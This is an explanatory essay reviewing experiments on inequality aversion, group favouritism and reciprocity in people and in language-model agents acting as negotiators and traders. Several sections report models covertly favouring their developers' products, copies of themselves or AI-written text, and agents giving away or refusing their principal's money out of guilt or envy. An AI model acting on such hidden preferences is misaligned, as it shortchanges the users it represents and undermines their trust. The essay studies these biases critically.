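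The envious groups in Harvest sustained their orchard but also lost huge amounts to fines, each of which destroyed as much value as 51 apples. In a separate two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples, though they gained nothing themselves, behaviour indistinguishable from spite. Guilty agents caused no such losses, but others could exploit them, and guilt worked in Cleanup only when a large part of the group had it.

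### How language models compare

An early attempt to measure α and β in a language model found a stronger aversion to being ahead than to being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Gemma-7B, a small Google model, divide sums of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each sum. They estimated an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.54, compared with the human values they give of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

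The exact numbers are doubtful. Gemma accepted essentially any positive offer, but a responder with an α of 0.45 would refuse anything below 24% of the sum. A responder who accepts 1 unit out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125, so the model seems even less envious than estimated.

The evidence of guilt is weaker, because Corazzini and colleagues estimated β from Gemma's offers, which averaged 46% to 48% in the versions where the players had names. Proposers also make generous offers because they fear a refusal. In the population Fehr and Schmidt assumed, even a proposer with a β of 0.25 offers 44%. A dictator game would have separated guilt from fear of refusal, because the recipient cannot refuse.

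*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models rejected low offers unless instructed to maximise their own payoff, though the results varied by model and prompt. A model's response may also depend on whose payoff is at stake. In Li and Shirado's experiment, GPT-4o rarely punished a player who had wronged it, which fits a low α. But the agents that Liu and colleagues tested punished even a 16–14 split when they were bystanders.

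Inducing an emotion in a model also affects how often it refuses unfair offers. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered several small models less than half of a sum between $5 and $15. They induced emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by directly altering the model's internal activity. Sadness and disgust made most of the models refuse more often, as they do in people. Tak and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from text about the ultimatum game.

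Without an induced emotion or a stated goal, the reasoning models in the study tended to maximise expected money when choosing between gambles. They were less self-interested when naming prices. Qwen3-4B, for example, would sell a set of household items for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 to buy them, whereas people usually ask more to sell something than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues think that training to be helpful may have taught the model to name fair prices instead of profitable ones. Like a guilty agent, a seller's agent with that habit would give its principal's money to buyers.

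*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares people with larger and newer models, each taking the role of one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. When they saw only their own share, people judged 80% of a set of fair or nearly fair shares acceptable, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the comparison, judged 33% acceptable. The three models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined mostly checked whether they had at least a quarter of the total value.

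This looks like strong envy, but the models gave up nothing by calling a share unacceptable, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game has to give up the share to reject it. A model could disapprove of a division and still take the money, so Gemma's acceptance of tiny offers doesn't directly conflict with the pirates' high standards.

In another version, the pirates could swap shares. Models made swaps that helped both sides in more than 80% of the cases where they were available, while people made them in fewer than half. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, and a substantial fraction of people did. This is evidence against a general sense of guilt in language models, though such a swap doesn't always reduce inequality.

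The question also affected the standard the models applied. They compared a share with a fair share when asked whether it was acceptable, but mostly considered their own gain when asked whether they wanted to swap. A firm that asks its agent "Is this offer acceptable?" might therefore get refusals that it would not get if it asked the agent to choose between two outcomes.

### Refusing with someone else's money

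If an agent refuses a counterpart's offer of 20 out of 100, its principal loses 20. A person who refuses such an offer gets whatever satisfaction comes with refusing, but an agent's principal may lose the money without knowing about the offer. Refusing may be a poor use of the principal's money, even though people find a refusal by a model acting for someone no less appropriate than one by a human, according to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026).

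In a single anonymous deal, a refusal can't improve any later offer, so a principal who cares only about money would want the agent to accept. By the formula, a principal deciding in person would refuse an offer of 20 out of 100 only if their α were above one third. An agent might reasonably refuse on behalf of a principal with an α that high, but it would need to know their preferences.

People can learn fairly quickly how someone else feels about unfair offers. In the first experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), 200 participants responded to ultimatum game offers on behalf of another player and were told after each response what that player would have preferred. For half of the participants, this player wanted to refuse all unfair offers, including those in the player's own favour. A model in which participants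 inferred the player's envy and guilt fitted their choices better than one in which they learned a separate response to each offer.

The participants also picked up the preferences of the players they had served. When they later decided for themselves, those who had served the player with guilt refused favourable offers about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than the others did. An AI agent that keeps learning from its clients might similarly carry one client's sense of fairness into another client's negotiations. To prevent this, a developer could store what the agent learns about each client separately.

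Repeated dealing gives even a selfish principal a reason to want refusals, just as further rounds can justify punishing a free-rider. Suppose that refusing 20 has a probability *p* of raising the counterpart's offers to 40 in each of *n* later deals, and that the agent otherwise goes back to accepting 20. The refusal costs 20 now and gains 20 × *p* × *n* on average, so it is worthwhile if

*p* × *n* > 1.

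With ten deals to come, any chance above 10% is enough to justify rejecting the offer. An agent can make this calculation without disliking inequality, and unlike an envious agent, it will accept the 20 in the last deal.

A policy of refusing low offers can benefit an agent's principal even in one-off deals, if enough counterparts know about it. Suppose an agent publishes a rule that it refuses anything below 40, and a fraction *q* of counterparts know the rule and believe it. They offer 40, while the others offer 20 and are refused. The principal receives 40 × *q* on average, compared with 20 if the agent accepted every offer, so the principal earns more with the rule if more than half of counterparts believe it. The agent could lose less money by refusing only some low offers, chosen at random. If counterparts would offer less than 20 to an agent they knew would accept anything, the rule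 needs fewer believers to be worthwhile.

Fehr and Schmidt's model likewise implies that a high threshold for accepting offers helps a responder only if the proposer knows about it. A proposer who knows the responder's α offers exactly the minimum that the responder will accept, while one who doesn't bases the offer on responders in general. In their assumed population, a selfish proposer without this knowledge offers everyone a third of the money, and the most envious tenth of responders refuse and get nothing.

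Counterparts may know which model they are dealing with but not its instructions, so their best offer depends on how many copies of that model refuse low offers. If a fraction *f* of the copies refuse anything below a third and the rest accept anything, a selfish proposer keeps 1 − *f* on average by offering almost nothing and two thirds by offering a third. When *f* is more than a third, offering a third is more profitable, so all the copies get better offers. But each principal would still prefer their own agent to accept the occasional low offer, and if enough principals arranged that, the better offers would disappear, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

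Applying a rule about shares also requires information that agents often lack. In the laboratory, both players know the sum being divided. A buyer's agent sees a price of $68 but doesn't know that the seller would accept anything above $30, and the seller could pretend to be making almost no profit. The agent can apply a limit on the price alone, such as $60, without knowing the seller's position, but it will lose some deals with sellers who can't go that low.

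Guilt in a representative costs the principal money more directly. Suppose the seller doesn't know what the bicycle is worth to the buyer and asks only $35. The buyer would gain $35 and the seller $5. A buyer's agent with a β above 0.5 would offer $50 instead, so that each side gains $20, and this would give away $15 of its principal's money. Some principals would approve, but the agent should have a reason to think its own principal would before it pays.

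The case for guilt is stronger for an independent participant, because no principal loses out when it is generous. An agent that schedules work for a team faces a situation much like the one in Cleanup, where guilt led agents to do the necessary work without any fines. Since others can exploit guilty agents, guilt is better suited to a closed group in which every member has it than to an open market where anyone can bring an agent without it.

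## In-group favouritism and parochialism

A closed group has to treat members and outsiders differently. When an AI agent does this, it may be favouring insiders, harming outsiders or carrying out a duty of its role. Suppose two firms fish the same waters and each runs several agents. One agent favours insiders by sharing its weather forecasts only with its firm's other agents. Another harms outsiders by spending the firm's money to cut the rival's nets. A third bargains hard over quotas because the firm gave it that task.

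Experimenters can easily confuse favouring insiders with harming outsiders. If an agent must split ten points between an insider and an outsider, every extra point for one is a point less for the other. To tell favouritism from harm, an experimenter needs to see how the agent treats somebody whose group it doesn't know. An agent that gives 7 points to an insider and 5 to everybody else is favouring insiders, while one that gives 3 to an outsider and 5 to everybody else is harming outsiders.

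A duty that comes with a role depends on the job, not on which group the people involved belong to. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nanny, who has a duty to care for a child because the parents pay for it. The duty applies only within limits set by the contract and not during holidays. One way to tell such a duty from attachment to a group is to give an agent a new principal. An agent that moves from one firm to its rival and bargains equally hard for the rival is loyal to its principal, while one that still goes easy on its former firm is attached to a group.

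Evidence that groups do well when their members favour one another therefore can't justify an agent's loyalty to its principal, which needs its own reasons. One is that people can't safely delegate a purchase to an agent that might put somebody else first. Another is that the seller usually knows whom the agent acts for and can send an agent too. Neither reason requires the agent to lie to the seller or wish them ill. The reasons also don't follow from what people expect. Earp and colleagues point out that their framework describes the norms people apply to different relationships without showing that those norms are right.

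### Copies of the agent and products of its developer

Suppose the agents buying and selling the bicycle are copies of the same model, and they reach agreement more easily than two different models would. They may have a good reason unrelated to loyalty, since each can predict what the other will do. If two copies always make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, both do better by cooperating. An agent isn't parochial if it would deal just as easily with a different model that it could predict equally well. But if the buyer's agent accepts $68 because the seller's agent is a copy, it is spending its principal's money to favour an insider.

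Existing models don't seem to consistently favour copies of themselves. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of different models play a 20-round public goods game with 10 points a round. In some games they falsely told each model that its opponent was the same model. This claim lowered contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both models were instructed to put collective welfare first, but raised them by 2.0 to 3.3 points when both were instructed to maximise their own payoffs. A general preference for copies would have raised contributions in both cases. The differences shrank to at most about 0.6 points when the instructions were reworded and the models were no longer given reminders between rounds or asked for their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated the reminders as hints, so the original wording may have caused part of the effect.

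There is better evidence that models favour their developers' products. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which model they were, sometimes falsely, and then asked them for advice. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o rated a proposal for security software at 5.74 if the software ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.60 and 5.88. These differences are small, but the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such tests, which also covered job candidates and a hospital chatbot. Telling the models to be neutral made almost no difference.

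A developer can have a legitimate claim on an agent. Anthropic, for example, lists itself among Claude's principals, along with the businesses that build on the model and their users. Similarly, a shop assistant may recommend the shop's own brand, and customers expect it. But Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI systems layered, because the company that provides the system shapes how it treats the user and may have interests that the user can't see. Somebody who asks an agent for independent advice has asked it to put their interests first, so a hidden preference for the developer's products violates the agent's duty to them.

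In Lehr and colleagues' experiments, the models' bias depended on the name they were given in the instructions. Even when told that they were an invented model called Kingo, they associated its fictitious maker with positive words. Nobody had given the models a sales role, so this looks much more like a minimal-group effect than a duty to an employer.

### Group bias in people

In the minimal-group experiments of Tajfel and colleagues, people divided rewards between others, so favouring their own group cost them nothing. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined studies of whether people bear costs more willingly for insiders. On average, people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more cooperative than one about an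 outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

Balliet and colleagues found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations in social dilemmas and similar games, where each player's result depends on what the other does, but only 0.19 in games without this mutual dependence, such as the dictator game. They also found that the bias came from favouring insiders rather than treating outsiders worse.

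One explanation is that people expect insiders to reciprocate. This fits the stronger bias in social dilemmas and the finding that bias is stronger when both players know each other's group than when only one does. If your partner doesn't know you're in their group, you have less reason to expect special treatment. Bias is weaker when players move in turn, perhaps because the later player can respond to what the other did. Expected reciprocity can't easily explain the bias that remains in dictator games, where the recipient can give nothing back.

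If this explanation is mostly right, people favour insiders largely because they expect insiders to cooperate. An agent with good evidence about a particular partner would have much less need to consider which group the partner belongs to.

### How altruism and hostility could have evolved together

People sometimes treat outsiders worse. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) cites an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group. They also punished people who had been ungenerous to a member of their group, and punished outsiders more severely than insiders for the same offence.

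Choi and Bowles built a model of how generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together. Each person is either an altruist or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the 26 members of their generation in the group share equally. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.026 if everyone in the other group is tolerant, and proportionately less if only some are. Hostile people gain nothing from such meetings. If everyone in every group were of the same type, each person would receive the following:

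| | Tolerant | Hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Not an altruist | 0.026 | 0 |

(There are no war deaths to subtract, because evenly matched groups don't fight in the model.)

In this model, everyone would be best off in a world of tolerant altruists, but such a world wouldn't last. An altruist who stops contributing saves 0.01 and loses less than 0.001 in shared benefits. Tolerant people never fight, so they are vulnerable to groups with many hostile altruists. Suppose two groups go to war, and the share of hostile altruists is 20 percentage points higher in one than in the other. If the stronger group wins, half of the other group's survivors die and the winners' children take over the losers' territory.

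Hostile altruists usually do worse than other members of their group, since 14% of them die in each war. They spread because their groups replace other groups. Neither trait could spread alone, because hostile people who aren't altruists won't risk their lives, and altruists lose out to free-riders if there is no war.

The simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 4% of people were hostile altruists and 24% of meetings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were hostile altruists and about three-quarters of meetings were hostile. A population could switch from the peaceful state to the warlike one in under 200 generations.

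This is a problem for premise 1 of the argument for copying. A world of hostile altruists is worse for everyone than a world of tolerant people who contribute nothing, so a trait that helps groups win wars may still leave people worse off overall.

The model also gives reason to think that a developer can separate altruism from parochialism. It represents them as separate genes that recombine freely, so tolerant altruists are born in every generation, and only selection keeps them rare. A developer can choose that combination directly, or choose one that isn't in the model, such as an agent that cooperates with outsiders but defends its group when they attack. Even in people the link between the traits may be weak. Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found such genes, and that teaching can readily redirect or override human parochialism.

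Some developers already try to choose dispositions directly. Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, though the company warns that Claude may not always live up to it. Later selection could also undo a good choice. If firms kept copying whichever team of agents had taken the most from its rivals, they would recreate the pressure that linked altruism to hostility in the model and might also reward spite.

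### What makes AI agents favour a group

Early tests suggested that language models had learned both favouritism and hostility from human text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some of those with further training, wrote favourably about insiders and unfavourably about outsiders. The test did not measure whether a model would give anything up to favour insiders.

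Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested how agents behave when being generous means giving something up. The study used fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. In the basic design, eight agents were split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a log of what it had given and received. Each agent then made separate decisions in conditions that differed in only one respect, such as whether it could see the log or the group labels.

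In the free version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, while in the costly version it could keep as many as it liked. The table shows how many more points the insider received than the outsider because of the label alone, and how much a history of ten rounds added to that difference.

| Extra points for the insider | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by history, costly |
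| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Labels had much less effect when the agent could keep points for itself than when giving was free. Among the twelve OpenAI models that showed a clear label effect in the free version, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. GPT-4.1 mini, which was studied more closely, gave everything to one side in more than half of its free decisions, but never did so when it could keep points. Chen attributes the difference to free choices inviting a model to act out its group membership. All the earlier minimal-group studies of language models that Chen could find had used a free task, so they probably exaggerated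 the effect of labels.

History had a large effect on most models, and favouritism generally grew with the number of rounds. Agents also favoured newcomers who carried their group's label, even without having dealt with them before. Favouritism rose partly because the agents gave away more overall. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history, and at most 2.8 with one. But they also gave insiders a larger share of what they gave away, and after a history, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra gave insiders practically all of it.

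A history could matter because agents become attached to their group or because they copy what the group does. To test which explanation was right, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones and hid the labels in the final decision, though agents could still recognise the candidates by name. The next table gives the insider's points minus the outsider's in the costly task.

| What the invented log showed | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | The agent's own group favoured the other |
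| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All eighteen models favoured the other group after seeing a log in which their own group had done so. Most of the agents were copying the behaviour they had observed. An agent with a fixed attachment to its group, or one repeating what it had read about minimal-group experiments, would have favoured its own group. The agents used the group label to decide which strangers to apply the copied behaviour to, although the stronger models gave more weight to an individual's own record when it conflicted with the label.

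Good behaviour in ordinary play is not enough to show that an agent is impartial, as Astra's results illustrate. Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions after real histories, but the other agents in its society were copies of Astra that also started with even splits, so it was never exposed to anything else. After a log in which each group favoured itself, Astra gave insiders 5.6 points more than outsiders. It was copying others more than itself, since the difference was 5.0 points when the log contained only other agents' favouritism and 0.2 when it contained only Astra's own supposed favouritism. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed a similar pattern.

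Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied its group's generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied its favouritism towards insiders. Chen's experiments don't show what caused this asymmetry, so Anthropic may not have intended it. Still, it is the best evidence so far that an AI agent can learn a group's cooperative norms without learning its parochial ones.

If most agents copy the norm they observe, a society of them can settle into either of two patterns, much like the populations in Choi and Bowles's model. A group will probably keep whichever pattern it starts with, even splits or favouritism. A developer who tests Astra only among its own copies could therefore miss how it would behave after joining a polarised group. Testing each agent in a group that already favours its own members would be more informative.

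The size of these effects depends on wording, especially in weaker models. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, though the nine stronger OpenAI models showed it under every wording Chen tried. The experiments measured favouritism better than hostility, since agents could withhold points from outsiders but couldn't destroy outsiders' points.

In a further experiment, agents had some reason for hostility because the other group excluded, blamed and robbed their group for five rounds. This had no general effect on favouritism, which rose in some models and fell in others. When members of an agent's own group mistreated it, most models kept eight or nine of their ten points instead of giving more to outsiders. A public reprimand from the rest of the group then restored the victim's stated attachment more than an apology or repayment did, which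 is also what one would expect if agents follow the group's norms.

### Favouritism between AIs

Agents will constantly deal with both people and other AI systems, which, unlike Blue and Gold, are groups that exist outside the laboratory. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whose mistakes a model is more likely to follow. Twelve open-weight models received questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. When the models had no information about who the participants were, they abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The next table shows the results when labels put all seven participants in the model's own group or in another one.

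| Basis of the groups | Majority from own group | Majority from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arbitrary colours | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The models followed a majority of fellow AIs more often than an unlabelled majority, but followed a human majority about as often as an unlabelled one (the fall to 11.8% isn't statistically significant). When groups were defined by colour or model family, the models discounted outsiders more than they favoured insiders, and the rise for a majority from the same model family isn't statistically significant. People in the cooperation experiments mainly favoured insiders, though trusting an answer is a different decision from sharing money.

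Discounting outsiders did no harm here because the outsiders were wrong, but the models also made poor use of correct answers from outsiders. When a single outsider gave the correct answer against a mistaken majority of insiders, the models followed the majority 21.4% of the time on average, more often than they did without the outsider. Reasoning step by step before answering halved conformity to an unlabelled majority and removed most of the differences between groups.

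Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found a similar bias in agents that played human characters. The agents accepted wrong answers more often from characters who resembled their own. Hiding the characters' descriptions brought the bias close to zero, and telling the agents to judge arguments only on their merits also reduced it. Hiding identities is probably the safer remedy, since asking for neutrality barely worked in Lehr and colleagues' study.

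Hiding an author's name won't prevent favouritism if the writing style also triggers it. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between pairs of products, academic papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. Nothing in the question identified the authors. Models chose the product described by GPT-4 in 89% of cases, while people chose it in 36%. The gap was narrower for papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%).

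Suppose two people advertise similar bicycles, and only one used an AI assistant to write the advertisement. A buyer's agent with this bias could choose the bicycle with the AI-written advertisement even if the buyer would have preferred the other. Laurito and colleagues warn that people might have to pay for AI writing help just to avoid such discrimination.

The models may favour the style of AI-written prose rather than AI as a group. Either way, the buyer loses out. The agent could guard against both forms of bias by extracting the same set of facts from each advertisement and comparing only those. The evidence is limited, since the human comparison had only 13 participants and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

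### Protection from strangers

The best argument for parochialism is that outsiders may cheat. Suppose a deal earns an agent's principal $10 if the other side is honest and loses $30 if it isn't. The deal is worth making only if the other side is more than 75% likely to be honest. If 90% of insiders and 60% of outsiders are honest, a deal with an insider earns $6 on average, and a deal with an outsider loses $6. An agent that deals only with insiders would then protect its principal without being hostile to anyone.

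However, this policy turns away many honest outsiders and still lets the agent deal with dishonest insiders. Suppose the agent could instead pay $1 to check a record that reliably identifies cheats.

| Average gain per possible partner | Insider | Outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal without checking | $6 | −$6 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Check, and deal only with the honest | $8 | $5 |

Checking is better than relying on membership for both groups. Even a less reliable check could be worth paying for. If it missed one cheat in five, dealing with outsiders would still earn $2.60 on average.

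Where no record exists, the agent may be able to limit what a cheat can take, for example by having a third party hold the payment until the goods arrive. If this cut the loss from $30 to $5, dealing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of honesty was above one third, and the chance for outsiders is well above that.

A group label is also poor protection if anyone can copy it. People often recognise insiders by an accent or shared acquaintances, which are hard to fake quickly. An agent's label may be a single line of text, and in the experiments by Lehr and Soffer and their colleagues, one line was enough to change what a model favoured or whom it followed. If agents trust insiders without checking, cheats have a reason to pose as insiders. Once fewer than 75% of the agents with the label are honest, dealing with them loses money too.

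A label is more useful when others can verify it. A firm could sign its agents' messages so that others can check their origin, and promise to pay for any fraud the agents commit. That promise would be a good reason to trust the agents, but an outsider who made an equally reliable promise would deserve the same terms.

Premise 3 is therefore strongest when agents meet for the first time, have no records or common referee, and could be ruined by one bad deal. Group membership might then be the only information available. An agent that has verified another's membership can reasonably use it as evidence, while starting with small deals and remaining willing to trust outsiders as it learns more about them. A closed team of guilt-prone agents could similarly protect itself by admitting any agent that passes a test for guilt-proneness, whoever built it.

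## Cooperation that depends on reputation

An agent can judge a partner by how it has behaved rather than by its group, as the stronger models in Chen's experiments did when the two conflicted. Much human cooperation works this way, but it involves three different traits. A firm's fishing agent shows conditional cooperation, or matching for short, if it cuts its catch because a rival has just cut its own. It shows indirect reciprocity if it lends a net to a firm it has never dealt with because that firm is known for helping others. The third trait is behaving better when watched, as when the agent keeps to its quota only while an inspector is on board.

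These traits fail in different circumstances, so a developer could reasonably want one without the others. Matching what others give fails when people give back slightly less than they get. Indirect reciprocity fails when people believe false reports, and good behaviour under observation fails when the observer leaves.

### Matching what others do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how closely 44 students in Zurich matched each other's contributions in the public goods game from the running example. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. In each group, one randomly chosen student then had to give the amount in their table. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

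Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen students gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Only four students matched the others exactly. When the conditional cooperators didn't match exactly, they mostly gave less than the others' average, and only 12% of the entries in their tables were above it.

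A small shortfall adds up over repeated rounds. In the table below, each player gives 10 tokens in the first round and then a fixed share of the other three players' average contribution from the previous round. The exception is the free-rider, included in some cases, who never gives anything.

| Tokens given by each player who matches | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
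| Exact matching | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Giving 90% of the others' average | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Exact matching, one free-rider | 10 | 6.7 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Giving 90%, one free-rider | 10 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this shortfall, together with free-riding, explains why contributions usually decline. This explanation holds only if people's preferences stay the same as they gain experience. The students' answers hardly changed when they filled in the table again after the experiment, with no money at stake, but they had not yet experienced a decline.

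An AI agent could match others' contributions without the shortfall seen in humans. If all four players gave 10% more than the others' average, contributions would climb from 10 tokens to the maximum of 20 by the ninth round. Giving 11 tokens instead of 10 costs an agent's principal only 0.6 tokens, since 0.4 comes back. But giving 10% more can't make up for a free-rider. The other three would have to give one and a half times the average they see just to keep their own contributions from falling, which amounts to ignoring the free-rider. Matching is therefore worth copying, but agents in groups also need another way to deal with players who never give.

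### How models respond to a partner

Affonso's survey of how models match a partner is the widest, covering 25 models and 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Cooperation rates in these ten ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning, so a model's skill at games poorly predicts whether it will cooperate.

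Cooperation also changed a lot between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3. Neither trend holds across all of the developer's models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and cooperation fell from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A firm that upgrades its agent therefore can't assume that the new version will treat trading partners as the old one did.

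Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated when its partner had cooperated in the previous round, and how often it cooperated when its partner had defected.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Affonso's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
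| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |

Most of these models match their partners' behavior to some extent. GPT-5 Nano would make a poor representative in any long relationship because it turns down the gains from cooperation even when its partner offers them. Llama 3.3 70B is worse in one way, because its partners do slightly better by cheating it than by cooperating.

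The data don't justify the label "grudge-holder". Holding a grudge means refusing to cooperate even after the partner has started cooperating again, but these figures cover only the partner's previous move. An agent that simply copied that move would score 100% and 0% without holding a grudge. The difference in forgiveness between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro also rests on very few decisions, about eight out of 179 against five out of 181.

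The overall cooperation rates are not fully comparable either. The most expensive models played only against fixed strategies, once each, while the cheaper ones also played against one another, so Claude Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in about 72% of rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5's in about 50%. Haiku's response rates suggest that with Opus's partners it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds instead of 37%, so the choice of partners could explain nearly half of the gap between the two models. It can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because that model hardly ever cooperated with anyone.

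### The last round

Matching can break down when both players know which round is the last, because a player who cares only about points will defect in it. If both players expect this, cooperating in the round before brings no later reward, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. People don't fully follow this reasoning. Affonso reports that they typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round, and found much larger differences among models.

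| Cooperation rate | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |

Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the last round. The second explanation needs fewer assumptions. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rarely cooperated with a partner who had just defected, and they cooperated about as often in the last round as in the one before. An agent that copied its partner's previous move and ignored the approaching end of the game would do the same.

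Ignoring the approaching end of a game can be good for an agent's principal. In one of the games, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose the partner knows that the agent will keep copying the partner's previous move through round 10. Cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 gets the partner 3 + 5 = 8 points, while defecting in both rounds gets only 5 + 1 = 6, so the partner waits until the last round to defect. If the partner knows that the agent will defect in round 10 anyway, cooperating in round 9 gets the partner 3 + 1 = 4 points and defecting still gets 6, so the partner defects in round 9 and cooperation starts to break down earlier.

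An agent that matches its partner through the last round risks losing 1 point in that round, but it removes the partner's reason to defect in the first nine. The risk is worthwhile because mutual cooperation yields 2 points more per round than mutual defection. However, this depends on the partner expecting the agent to match. If the partner can't tell whether the agent will match, and cooperates in the last round too, the principal would earn 2 points more from an agent like Gemini 3 Pro.

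### Helping those with a good name

Matching requires two players to meet again. Indirect reciprocity can work even if they never do, because someone else rewards the helper. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that in experiments people help those who help others, and that much of internet commerce depends on buyers caring about sellers' reputations.

People need a rule for judging each act to decide who has a good reputation. Theorists usually study a game in which a donor can give up something to provide a larger benefit to a recipient, and observers then judge the donor good or bad. Three of the best-known rules differ only in how they judge the donor when the recipient already has a bad reputation.

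| What the donor does | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps someone with a good name | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses someone with a good name | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps someone with a bad name | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses someone with a bad name | Bad | Good | Good |

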